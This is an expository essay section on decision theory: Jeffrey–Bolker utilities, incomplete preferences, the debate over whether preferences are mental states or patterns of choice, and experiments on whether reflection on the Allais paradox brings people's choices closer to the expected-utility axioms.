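Jones calculated his 7.7 for the convertible in this way. But the Jeffrey–Bolker theory doesn't require there to be complete worlds, specified in every detail. "Convertible and holiday" has a value, and so does the more detailed "convertible, holiday and a breakdown in the mountains".

Jones doesn't have to start from the details either. If he values the convertible at 10 overall, at 14 with the holiday and at 5 without it, these values are consistent only if the holiday has a probability of 5/9. He thinks the probability is 30%, so he has to change at least one of the four numbers, but it could be any of them. The main axiom, *averaging*, requires that a proposition be no better than the best way it could be true and no worse than the worst.

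The theory also avoids Savage's impossible acts, because it covers only propositions that the person considers possible. A person's own actions are propositions too, so the probability of a long life can depend on whether they smoke. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025) points out that people in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory have beliefs about themselves, and not only about the world outside them as in Savage's.

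The disadvantage is that we can infer even less from a person's preferences. Suppose someone gives good news a value of 1 and bad news a value of −1, and thinks each has a probability of ½. Their preferences also fit values of ⅔ and −2 with probabilities of ¾ and ¼. Both give an average of 0, and adjusting the values and probabilities of all other propositions to match keeps the whole ranking the same. So we can't tell from the person's preferences whether they think good news is more likely than bad. The philosopher James Joyce thinks we shouldn't expect preferences to settle this, and would add separate conditions on which propositions a person finds more likely. That is reasonable for people describing their own values, since they can consult their beliefs directly.

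In the button example, you now need only a probability that you will ever press it, which you revise as the days pass. Suppose you start with a probability of ½ that you never will, ¼ that you will press it on the first day, ⅛ on the second, and so on. Your expected utility is 0 at the start and about −7.8 after three days without a press. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so you should press it. Demski admits that if waiting had some benefit, an agent could consistently keep believing that it would eventually press the button, yet never press it.

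One critic agrees that people value things like human welfare rather than particle positions, but thinks they can have a utility function over those things. The critic also doubts that probabilities are always easier to calculate than utilities. Suppose a machine presses the button when a randomly chosen computer program finishes running. We can simulate the machine for as many days as we like, but no method can calculate, to whatever accuracy we want, the probability that it will ever press the button.

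The critic seems right that the button is a weak reason to give up utility functions, since few ordinary preferences depend on infinitely many days. But Demski's objection to complete worlds doesn't rely on the button, because Jones can value a convertible without ever having valued a complete world.

### Missing comparisons

People also have no answer to some questions about their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether everyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. A small bonus can show whether someone is indifferent between two options or unable to compare them. If someone is indifferent between jobs as a teacher and a nurse, an extra £100 a year for teaching will make them prefer teaching. If they can't compare the jobs, they may still be unable to choose after the pay rise.

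In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms and proved a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem without it. If a person prefers one lottery to another, Aumann's utility function gives the preferred lottery a higher expected utility. But a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference, because the function also ranks lotteries that the person can't compare. Another function that fits their preferences equally well may rank those lotteries in the opposite order.

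Savage guessed that giving up completeness would be a "blind alley" that made the theory much less powerful and hardly more realistic. Many philosophers now represent a person with incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, and count one option as better only if every function ranks it higher. For example, someone choosing a job might have one function that emphasises free time and another that emphasises excitement.

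| Job | Free-time function | Excitement function |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 10 | 6 |
| Nurse | 7 | 9 |
| Half of each | 7.5 | 7.2 |

The two functions disagree about every pair of jobs, so the person has no preference between any of them but still has to choose. The philosopher Isaac Levi would allow only options that are best according to at least one function, which excludes the mixed job. A more permissive rule excludes an option only if some other option is better according to every function, so it allows the mixed job. Levi's rule seems better if the person can toss a coin, because a toss between the two full-time jobs has expected utilities of 8.5 and 7.5 on the two functions, both higher than the mixed job's.

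A more cautious rule is to choose the option with the highest minimum score. Without the coin, that is the mixed job, whose lower score is 7.2. The excitement function still represents the same preferences if we multiply it by ten, but the minimums become 10 for teaching, 7 for nursing and 7.5 for the mixed job, so the rule now selects teaching. To use the rule, the person needs a common scale for the two functions, which their preferences don't provide.

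In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested how someone could exploit these missing comparisons, as a seller can exploit circular preferences. Suppose the person has an offer to teach with a £100 bonus. They can't compare it with the nursing job, so they might swap. They also can't compare nursing with teaching without the bonus, so they might swap again, which would leave them with the same teaching job but without the £100.

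But nothing in their preferences requires them to make either swap. They can also protect themselves by never taking an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up the job with the bonus, they would refuse the same job without it and stay with nursing. This rule is a convincing answer to Chang's example because it never makes them choose against a preference, provided that their definite preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming and they plan ahead.

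A stronger argument for completeness is that people without complete preferences might miss out on gains. Suppose one swap would raise the free-time function by 5 and lower the excitement function by 1, while another would raise excitement by 5 and lower free time by 1. The person will be offered one of the swaps, with an even chance of each. If they always refuse swaps they can't compare with what they have, they gain nothing. If they resolve in advance to accept whichever swap comes, they gain an average of ½ × 5 − ½ × 1 = 2 on both functions. But the more resolutions like this they make, the more they act like someone with complete preferences who adds the two functions together. This is a good reason to settle one's priorities before a long series of trades, but it doesn't show that someone who chooses between two jobs once is mistaken to leave them uncompared.

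### Can a function guide people who don't know it?

Defenders of expected utility answer many of these difficulties by saying that a utility function has to exist, but nobody has to write it down. The post *Against utility functions* objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes people can know their utilities precisely, calculate them in time to make decisions, and make a single plan at the start for everything they will ever do. In the comments, one defender replies that the theorem assumes none of this, and that only an agent that chooses by consulting an explicit formula would need such abilities. Another adds that making one plan in advance is mathematically equivalent to planning as you go.

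The defenders are right about the theorem, and a person's brain wouldn't have to store a million values, since it could use a simpler rule to produce each value when needed. But mathematical equivalence doesn't make the planning feasible. Suppose someone faces ten yes-or-no decisions and learns the answer to one yes-or-no question between each decision and the next. They may have to decide in any of 1,023 situations, and the number of possible plans has 308 digits. Also, a function can fully represent someone's preferences only if those preferences are complete, so someone who really can't compare teaching with nursing has no such function.

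Even if the function exists, it doesn't help someone who can't consult it. *Against utility functions* also warns about people who think they know their utility function and then do bizarre things because of it.

Savage mainly wanted to use the axioms to check decisions for inconsistency, and to make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones. In one of Savage's examples, a businessman is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election matters to its value. He decides that he would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys it. He has used the sure-thing principle without assigning a number to anything. Savage admits that decisions are seldom this easy.

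When a decision is harder, people can stop and think about what they value. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models this within the Jeffrey–Bolker theory and proves a theorem about when it is worthwhile. Suppose Jones has considered the holiday but not the risk of illness, so he values the convertible at 7.7 and the sedan at 8. He thinks an evening's reflection is equally likely to raise the convertible's value to 9.7 or lower it to 5.7, and will leave the sedan's at 8. If he reflects first and then picks the better car, his expected value is ½ × 9.7 + ½ × 8 = 8.85, compared with 8 if he buys the sedan at once. But he can do this calculation only if he already has some idea of what he might conclude.

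## Are preferences states of mind or patterns of choice?

If a preference is a state of mind, Jones may discover what he prefers during his evening of reflection, and what he then says is evidence about his utilities. But if a preference is only a pattern in what he chooses, we have to see which car he buys, because his thoughts about convertibles don't show what he prefers.

The answer also affects how we interpret different descriptions that fit the same choices. The person who bet evenly on rain might think rain is 50% likely, or might think it is 80% likely and care less about money on wet days. If preferences are just patterns of choice, these two descriptions may mean the same thing.

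### Samuelson's shopper

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of shopping that did without utility. Economists who followed Pareto had stopped treating utility as an amount of pleasure, but they still explained purchases by a ranking in the shopper's head, which nobody could observe. Samuelson wanted to start from the purchases and drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in Guala, *Preferences*). His main assumption, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a shopper who buys basket B when they could have afforded basket C will buy C only when they can't afford B. The shopper with the apples and oranges broke this rule by buying each basket in a week when the other was cheaper.

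In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the axiom and derived from it everything that the older theory of rankings implied about demand. Afriat's theorem later showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Beck (2024) points out in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that a programme meant to eliminate utility produced tools for calculating it.

People also use "revealed preference theory" to name both a rule that economists should consider only choices as evidence and a claim about what preferences are. According to this claim, "she prefers X to Y" just means that she would choose X in certain circumstances when Y was available. Beck calls this a narrow behaviourism because it concerns only the economist's technical term. An economist who holds this view can still mean to describe her state of mind when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine. Guala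 reports that recent historians doubt that Samuelson ever held this view. Guala also reports that the phrase "revealed preference" doesn't occur in Samuelson's 1938 article.

Economists had good reasons to want such a theory. Choices were their main data, and if a preference simply is a pattern of choice, nobody has to make a risky inference from choices to preferences. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives a more modern reason. People choose out of habit, impulse or duty, or after long thought, and psychologists disagree about how these processes work. Economists who make no assumptions about the processes can use one theory for all these choices, and for those of rats and pigeons too.

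Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strong version in 2008. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) summarises their view as holding that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent in every respect. On this view, the two descriptions of the rain bettor differ only because a further choice, such as a bet after a trusted forecast, could separate them. If two utility functions imply the same choice in every possible case, nothing a person says or feels could favour one over the other.

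### The wax apple

Suppose someone takes a biscuit instead of a real apple because they think the apple is made of wax. They would much rather have the apple. An observer who infers their preference from this choice alone will wrongly conclude that they prefer the biscuit, and will be surprised when the person touches the apple, realizes it is real, and puts the biscuit down.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman concludes from cases like this that preferences can't be choices. A choice results from both a preference and a belief, so an observer who sees the choice has to know one of them to infer the other. For Hausman, a preference is a *total comparative evaluation*. It is comparative because it ranks options against each other, and total because it includes everything the person considers relevant, including moral duties. It can be careless, ill informed or based on a whim.

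Hausman thinks economists already treat preferences as states of mind, whatever they say about them. No single voter can choose who wins an election, but to predict someone's vote we need to know which candidate they want to win. Game theorists likewise give players utilities for results that depend on another player's move.

Another problem is that if preferring the falafel just is choosing it, "she chose the falafel because she preferred it" explains nothing. The economist Ken Binmore, who defends revealed preference, accepts this. In a passage quoted in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (Vredenburgh 2023), he calls the ordinary explanation the "Causal Utility Fallacy". On his view, we say that Pandora prefers b because she chooses it, not that she chooses b because she prefers it.

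On Hausman's view, only one of the two descriptions of the rain bettor gets the person's beliefs right. We could learn which one by asking the bettor how likely rain is, or by seeing whether they pack an umbrella.

### Putting beliefs on the menu

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts the point about beliefs but uses beliefs only to describe the options. The person at the table was choosing between a biscuit and what they took to be a wax ornament. Described this way, their choice correctly reveals a preference for biscuits over wax, but no preference between biscuits and real apples. On this view, economists need to know what people believe about their options, but not what motivates them.

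As Beck explains, Thoma sets two conditions on how a person's options are described. The description must agree with the person's beliefs about the options, and it must include any feature that would change their choice if they believed it was present or absent. In Thoma's example, a woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, but tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. The description of her options must mention the meeting, but it can leave out the colour of the cup.

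Thoma also uses this example against the view that preferences are states of mind. To make the woman's choices consistent, we have to say that she prefers "coffee on a day without an important meeting" to "tea on a day without an important meeting". But on an ordinary morning she may not think about meetings at all. A simple taste for coffee explains her choice then, and a wish to stay calm explains her choice on the other morning. The detailed preferences in the economist's model only summarize what she does. On this view, there is no factual difference between two utility functions that both fit all her choices. There is still a fact about which desires led to those choices, which psychologists could study and she could probably report.

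Hausman replied that the assumption of fixed preferences is an idealisation on any view. Choices are no more detailed than desires. The woman just drank coffee one day and tea the next, and she may surprise an observer by having tea for a sore throat. So an economist can describe her options in as much detail as the problem requires and ignore further detail.

Hausman also asked what it means to prefer something one has never had to choose. Someone who has never faced a choice between toast and bran flakes may still prefer toast. Saying that they *would* choose toast means that they are already disposed to take it if they believe both are available. Hausman thinks this disposition is the same thing as a mental preference.

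Thoma (2023), in *Reply to Hausman*, agrees about idealisation but sees no guarantee that people have any attitudes at the level of detail that makes their choices consistent. For example, a model may rank whole baskets of shopping while the shopper thinks only about price and sugar. That is a good reason not to treat a fitted utility function as a description of someone's mind, but it doesn't address the toast example. The disposition exists before any choice does, and people often seem to know what they would choose without having to make the choice.

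Beck objects to Thoma's second condition. The description of the woman's options includes the meeting but not the colour of the cup, and the obvious reason is that she cares about staying calm and not about colours. In that case the economist is using information about her motives and calling it a description of her options. Thoma could answer that an economist can discover which features matter by watching what she drinks when a meeting appears in her diary, without asking why. That would work for coffee, because the economist can observe many mornings, but much less well for careers, which most people choose only a few times.

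Now suppose that an observer sees the woman only on mornings without a meeting. One utility function always ranks coffee above tea, and another ranks tea higher only before meetings. Both summarize her past choices equally well, but Beck points out that the first is wrong about whatever produces them. On Beck's view, there is a fact about which function is right, and psychological evidence or the woman's own account could reveal it before she ever has a meeting.

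### Can a pattern explain anything?

Critics of revealed preference say that nothing can explain itself, and that a good scientific theory should identify causes. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh 2020) replies that both objections assume a view of explanation that economists can reject. Economists can instead adopt *unificationism*, the view that we explain facts by deriving many of them from a few patterns. A ranking can replace a long list of separate choices, so on this view the ranking would help explain each choice by showing how it fits with the others. An economist who accepts this has a reason to prefer the utility function that covers the most behaviour in the simplest way. That function would be a better explanation, but it needn't match anything in the person's mind.

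In a later paper, Vredenburgh argues that patterns of behaviour can be causes as well. The main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Dogs and cats live on a grid, and each animal stays where it is if enough of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square where enough of them would be. If the threshold is 40%, a dog with eight neighbours moves if three of them are dogs but stays if four are. When the groups are about the same size, the grid stays mixed if every animal's threshold is below a third and becomes segregated if it is above a third.

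Changing the thresholds changes the result, so on a common account of causation the thresholds are a cause of the result. But the model leaves out why dogs move. Fear of cats, habit or a wish to be near relatives could each produce the same threshold, and the explanation of the result would be the same in each case.

Beck doubts that this helps someone who identifies preferences with choices. Suppose somebody bumps the coffee drinker's elbow so that she picks up tea. By the independence axiom, if she chooses tea over coffee, she should also choose a coin toss for tea over one for coffee. But the bump won't make her want the coin toss for tea. Her choices normally go together because something in her produces both, not because one causes the other. This objection doesn't apply to a threshold, which is a lasting disposition rather than a single movement. A threshold also looks more like a state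 of the dog, although Vredenburgh denies that it must really be a psychological state.

Another case, which Beck takes from Guala, shows what a pattern of choices leaves out. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will pay, and regrets that there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret suggests that he would contribute if he expected others to, even though he has never done so. Someone who thinks of preferences as states of mind can easily explain why the regret is evidence of this, which is harder to explain if nothing lies behind the pattern.

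### Dispositions and hidden causes

Guala thinks preferences are dispositions, like the solubility of salt, rather than behaviour or, in general, states of mind. Salt is soluble even while it is dry, and people knew this long before chemists could explain it. A preference is a disposition to choose in a certain way given certain beliefs, so it can't be behaviour alone.

The same disposition can have different causes. Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since, showing the same preference each time. The first time his stomach turned, the second time he remembered the illness and decided against it, and the third time he refused out of habit.

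Sometimes the cause isn't psychological. For example, a buyer comparing three cars two at a time might always pick the one that is better on at least two of comfort, speed and price.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Y | Z | X |

The buyer prefers car X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Majority voting produces the same cycle if we replace the three qualities with three members of a hiring committee and the cars with candidates. The buyer might avoid the cycle if the cars were presented differently, but the committee would have to change its voting rules.

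Guala's view suggests that two utility functions describe the same preference if, for every set of beliefs, they imply the same choices. The preference can still have different causes, which psychologists would need to find in Tony's case and researchers who study institutions would need to find in the committee's.

Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real states of mind. They argue that economists could use only choices as evidence and still have theories about minds, just as archaeologists use pots and ruins as evidence for theories about the people who left them. Scientists normally accept, at least provisionally, that the things their best theories posit, such as electrons, are real. The best theories of choice posit preferences and beliefs, so Dietrich and List conclude that economists should accept these as real too. They don't think this turns economics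 into brain science, because the same state of mind could arise from different physical processes.

The argument is only as strong as the theories it relies on. None of the students in Dembo and colleagues' study maximised expected utility exactly, which is a reason to doubt that people have the particular utility functions in that theory. But prospect theory also posits states of mind that guide choice, so the argument still supports the view that people have preferences of some kind.

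Dietrich and List discuss rival explanations of Sen's dinner guest, who takes the medium apple when there are three sizes, and the small one when the large apple is gone. The guest may have a complicated ranking of apples paired with menus, or may simply like big apples and follow a rule of politeness. Even if both explanations predict the same choices, they attribute different thoughts to the guest, so at most one is right. We could ask the guest, or see which explanation better fits what else we know about them. If no evidence settled it, Dietrich and List would choose the simpler explanation. But they don't think every difference between utility functions is real, since the zero and the unit are arbitrary.

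### Making sense of a whole person

Ramsey, Davidson and Lewis belong to a tradition, often called *interpretivism*, that ties beliefs and desires more closely to our attempts to understand each other. On this view, a person's utilities are whichever ones make the best sense of that person as a whole. In 1927 Ramsey suggested that a chicken can be said to believe a kind of caterpillar is poisonous if it avoids eating such caterpillars in the right way, even if nothing further is going on in its head.

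Davidson was interested in people, who talk as well as choose. An interpreter has to work out what someone believes, what they want and what their words mean all together, because each is needed to establish the others. The interpreter can do this only by assuming that the person is mostly right about the world and mostly consistent, which is known as the *principle of charity*. Davidson compared it to an assumption about length. If our measurements implied that A was longer than B, B longer than C and C longer than A, we would suspect the measurements.

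In 1974 Lewis imagined that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and wanted to know what he believed and desired. Lewis thought the answer was the set of attitudes that best satisfies our ordinary principles about people. For example, Karl's attitudes should make sense of his actions and be ones that a person with his history could reasonably have. Thoma quotes Lewis's remark that decision theory is a systematic version of such "platitudes".

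An interpretation can fit everything a person does and still attribute bizarre desires to them. In a 1983 paper, Lewis considered someone who seems to want a long life. Perhaps they actually want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want a life lasting an even number of weeks. If they know they were born on a Tuesday, both desires lead to the same actions. Lewis's solution was that some properties are more *natural* than others, because they mark real similarities between things. Long lives have something in common, while the lives that satisfy the second desire are an arbitrary mixture. Other things being equal, an interpretation is better if it attributes desires for more natural things. This counts against interpreting the fruit trader as having dated utilities, or someone as valuing one exact sequence of twitches.

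Charity also rules out the anti-rational smoker. An interpretivist would agree with Armstrong and Mindermann that this requires assumptions that go beyond the evidence, but would say that those assumptions are part of what it means to have a wish. On this view, the smoker can't secretly want the opposite of everything we attribute to them.

Interpretivists think one utility function can be truer of a person than another only if it makes better sense of that person. Speech, emotions, upbringing and later choices are all evidence. If the rain bettor thinks rain is 80% likely, for example, they will probably carry an umbrella and be surprised by sunshine. But if two interpretations are equally good after everything is considered, then on this view there is no further fact about which is true.

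But people could have unnatural desires. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. If the man books painful operations for Tuesdays and says why, this strange attitude explains his behavior better than any ordinary one would. Naturalness can therefore be only one consideration among several, and Lewis gave no formula for weighing it against the others.

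### Does the theorem describe anyone?

If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms of a representation theorem, we can calculate probabilities and utilities that represent those preferences. This can seem to be a more precise way to find the person's beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, object that the theorem proves only that we *can* describe the person this way. The description could still be false, just as it would be false to describe a bank machine as a human teller.

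They ask us to suppose that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, then acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but somehow keeps his old preferences between options. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer match his beliefs and desires.

Other rules for combining beliefs and desires can also produce the same preferences. Suppose someone is indifferent between coffee for certain and an even chance of tea or cocoa. If they average the strengths of their desires, weighted by probability, those strengths could be 0 for tea, 1 for coffee and 2 for cocoa. But the strengths could instead be 1, 2 and 4, if the person raises each one to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. The gamble is then worth √(1 × 4) = 2, the same as coffee, and this rule agrees with expected utility about every lottery over the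 three drinks. The step from coffee to cocoa is as large as the step from tea to coffee on the first description, but twice as large on the second.

Meacham and Weisberg also doubt that the calculated utilities would match what we ordinarily mean by desire. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on groceries but not to save $10 on a computer that costs over $2,000. Others leave the room to avoid a cockroach they know is harmless. We could include a love of bargains or a passing impulse in their utilities, but then utility would be whatever remains of preference once we take away belief, and it would be trivial that people maximise it. On this view, rival utility functions can differ factually, and all of them may be wrong about the person. Only psychological research could show whether people have desires with definite strengths and how those desires affect their choices.

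The objection is convincing against anyone who thinks the theorem's numbers are a discovery about the mind. It is weaker against Lewis, who wanted to make sense of more than preferences. A Holmes with Moriarty's beliefs and desires would presumably fear different people and welcome different news, and Watson would soon notice. The two descriptions in the drinks example are harder to tell apart, because the person would need some way other than their choices to know whether their preference for cocoa over coffee is twice as strong as their preference for coffee over tea.

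## Does reflection bring people's preferences closer to expected utility?

Someone who isn't sure how much more they like cocoa than coffee may change their preferences as they think about it. Many defenders of expected utility rely on such changes. They accept that people often violate the axioms, but expect people to correct the violations once they notice them.

The axioms also leave people to decide how to resolve inconsistencies between their judgments and choices. Suppose someone is about to go for a walk and hears that deer may trample their garden while they are out. They put the chance at 10%, say that the garden is worth five walks to them, and stay at home. Their choice conflicts with their estimates, because going out would gain them one walk and lose them, on average, only half a walk (10% of five). Expected utility requires them to change something but doesn't determine what.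 They could go out, decide that the garden is worth more than ten walks, or decide that the deer are more than 20% likely to come.

Bradley (2015) argues more generally in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* that the principles of decision theory impose only consistency: "Rationality alone cannot decide for us what to think or to do". Bradley regards the standard theory as correct for people in *opinionated equilibrium*, who have formed a judgement about everything relevant to a decision and worked out what those judgements imply. People are rarely in that state. They can calculate expected utility once they know what the garden is worth to them and how likely the deer are, but the calculation won't tell them what the garden is worth.

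### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

Philosophers call the usual method of reflection *reflective equilibrium*. A person compares the principles they accept with their judgements about particular cases, and revises whichever they are less sure of until the two agree. This can mean giving up a principle that conflicts with firm judgements. Nelson Goodman described the method in the 1950s as the way we justify rules of logic, and John Rawls named it in 1971 in a book on justice.

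Suppose 1,000 people are drowning. A rescuer can save one of them for certain, or can draw one of 100 numbered balls from an urn and save everyone if it is ball 1. The rescuer prefers the certain rescue because the gamble will probably save nobody. But the balls are equally likely, so the gamble seems neither better nor worse if one of the 1,000, Sally, is saved on ball 2 instead of ball 1. The same is true of the next person, and we can go on moving people until each ball saves ten. Ten people then survive whatever the rescuer draws, which is clearly better than saving one. If none of the moves changed the value of the gamble, it was better than the certain rescue from the start.

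Many people would now give up their first preference. They might also notice that each drowning person has a 1% chance of surviving under the gamble and only a 0.1% chance under the certain rescue. But a rescuer who minds the risk of saving nobody can reject the argument at its first move. Moving Sally from ball 1 to ball 2 lowers the chance that nobody survives from 99% to 98%. This rescuer thinks the move makes the gamble better, so the argument no longer shows that the original gamble was better than saving one person. Buchak's theory allows this caution even if the rescuer values every life equally, but expected utility doesn't.

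So two careful people can reach different equilibria, one of which may not fit expected utility. Broome has also asked whether people can reason their way to a preference. The rescuer may become convinced that they ought to prefer the gamble but still prefer the certain rescue.

### Savage's hundred tickets

Allais put his problem to Savage at a conference in Paris in May 1952, and Savage made the choices that no utility function fits. Savage later rewrote the options as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, using prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million.

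| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 1B | nothing | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| 2A | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| 2B | nothing | $2.5 million | nothing |

Savage ignored tickets 12 to 100, which independence makes irrelevant. On the other eleven, each choice is between $500,000 for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. Savage preferred the certain $500,000, so he kept 1A and switched from 2B to 2A. He wrote, "I have corrected an error" (quoted in Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022, *When Choices Are Mistakes*).

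Savage's personal taste, not the table, determined which choice he changed. Someone who would rather have the 10 in 11 chance should switch from 1A to 1B instead.

Allais answered that a reflective person may keep both choices. A very prudent person can understand the table perfectly and still want 1A's guarantee. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, argues that Allais mainly wanted to know what a rational person may choose, rather than to predict what ordinary people do. Allais spoke of an "experimental definition of rationality". Mongin builds on this by proposing that experimenters collect people's considered judgements as well as their choices, use the judgements to pick out the people who seem rational, and see which decision rule those people endorse.

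Savage's table may also change people's choices without persuading them that the shared tickets are irrelevant. *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* reports an experiment in which the Allais pattern disappeared when the researchers split the outcomes, listing a single outcome as several smaller chances of the same prize. Savage's table splits the certain $500,000 in the same way, across three columns, so some people may switch because the guarantee is harder to see.

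### Arguing with the participants

In 1968 the decision theorist Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people choices that were likely to make them violate several principles of decision theory, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. These conversations let people explain themselves, but it is hard to know how much they were deferring to an expert.

In Slovic and Tversky's 1974 study, people who had made Allais's choices read Savage's argument against those choices, and people who had obeyed the axiom read Allais's argument against it. Few changed their minds, and violating the axiom remained the most common response. But the experiment had only 29 participants, and the choices were hypothetical.

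Researchers at the University of Osnabrück have since repeated the test with 147 people and paid each of them according to one of their choices. As before, each person read the argument against their first choice and then chose again.

| | Obeyed the axiom afterwards | Violated it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the axiom at first | 54 | 33 |
| Violated the axiom at first | 32 | 28 |

The number of people who violated Savage's axiom barely changed, going from 60 to 61. More than half of the original violators switched to following it, so the second row alone seems to support Savage. But 33 people who had followed the axiom switched to violating it after reading Allais's argument. An experiment that offers a second chance only to people who broke the axiom would miss those 33.

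The arguments did change the kind of violation people made. At first, violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse, 1B with 2A, for which nobody has suggested a good reason. Afterwards, 50 people made Allais's choices and only 11 made the reverse ones. Savage's argument seems to have removed many violations that people had no reason for, while Allais's seems to have given some people a reason they hadn't thought of. The researchers had displayed every option as ranges of numbered tickets, much as Savage did, which may be why Allais's pattern wasn't much more common than its reverse at first.

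Random answering could explain why more people stuck to the axiom than to Allais's choices after reading the case against their position. Of those who didn't switch, 54 obeyed the axiom both times and 17 made Allais's choices both times. But two of the four possible pairs of choices obey the axiom, and only one is Allais's, so people who answered at random would obey the axiom both times about four times as often as they would make Allais's choices both times. The experiment also had no group who chose again without reading anything, so we can't tell how many of the 65 people who switched did so because of an argument.

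### Letting people choose the axioms

Nielsen and Rehbeck first showed 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, six axioms as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries. For each axiom, participants decided whether to have a lottery selected for them according to the axiom or to choose for themselves, and this decision could affect what they earned. They then made 33 choices, many of which had produced violations in earlier studies. Finally, they saw each case in which they had violated an axiom they wanted to follow, and could change their choices, drop the axiom, do both or do nothing.

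Because some people might accept any rule an experimenter offers, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C gets C instead of A. About 85% of participants wanted the real axioms, and about 11% wanted the opposites.

Wanting to follow an axiom did not help participants obey it. They violated the axioms they had chosen 30% of the time and the others 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People can apparently approve of a rule and break it without noticing, which undermines Milton Friedman and Savage's 1952 suggestion that the appeal of the axioms was indirect evidence that people obey them. They reasoned that nobody would break such rules deliberately.

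The results of the last stage are below. The rows don't add up to 100% because some people changed their choices in a way that left a conflict, or changed both the choices and the rule.

| Rule the person wanted but broke | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
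| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online study | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online study | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a real axiom, they favored the axiom nearly four times out of five. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, but avoid claiming this of violations in general.

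The last two rows are much less favourable to expected utility. They come from a second study, of 500 people online, which concentrated on independence. Three times as many participants wanted independence as wanted its opposite, a rule with nothing to recommend it, so they could tell the two apart. But those who had chosen the opposite were just as willing to change their choices to fit their rule as those who had chosen independence.

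*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time and found that two axioms, transitivity and the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, were responsible for the overall result. For both, people sided more with the real axiom than with its opposite. The second requires that someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B. It differs from the independence axiom, and Sen's polite dinner guest breaks it. Bayle and colleagues then tested the second axiom on 451 new participants online and confirmed the result, though the effect was smaller.

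They found no such difference for the other four axioms, including independence. For some of these, the comparison was too weak to show much because so few people chose the opposites. One opposite had only seven violations to compare. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to recognise a violation of an axiom that involves mixing lotteries, even when someone points it out. If so, people who left their choices unchanged weren't necessarily rejecting the axiom.

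Some people probably left conflicts unresolved just because they were tired. In the main laboratory study, people left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, so more of them accepted the rules and had conflicts to deal with. In that version, the share of conflicts left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%.

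### Does the result depend on how researchers ask?

Critics of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment suspected that it favoured the axioms. The real axioms may have looked especially sensible next to their absurd opposites, and nothing in the materials suggested a reason to break them. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 237 people in Bonn that changed these features. It left out the opposites, called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules, and let people revisit all the relevant choices, whether or not they broke an axiom.

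They also picked pairs of lotteries in which people might have a reason to choose the worse one. In one pair, the first lottery pays €30 on 20 of a hundred numbers, €9 on 42 and nothing on 38. The second is slightly worse, paying €30 on 20 numbers, €9 on 38 and nothing on 42, but its prizes are assigned to different numbers. Someone who takes the better lottery has a 20% chance of getting nothing when the other would have paid €30, while someone who takes the worse one never misses out on more than €21. A person who hates regret might knowingly take the worse lottery, and so violate stochastic dominance.

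Support for the axioms was now much more uneven. While 83% of participants wanted to follow dominance, only 40% wanted to follow *branch independence*, the principle that changing a prize two lotteries share shouldn't reverse a preference between them. Allais's choices violate this principle. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if they ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Of the violations they could classify, 70% were intentional overall, compared with 45% for dominance and 91% for branch independence.

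Fewer than half of the participants could be classified individually. Of these 107 people, 26 never violated an axiom, 26 violated axioms only by mistake, and 55 violated them only intentionally.

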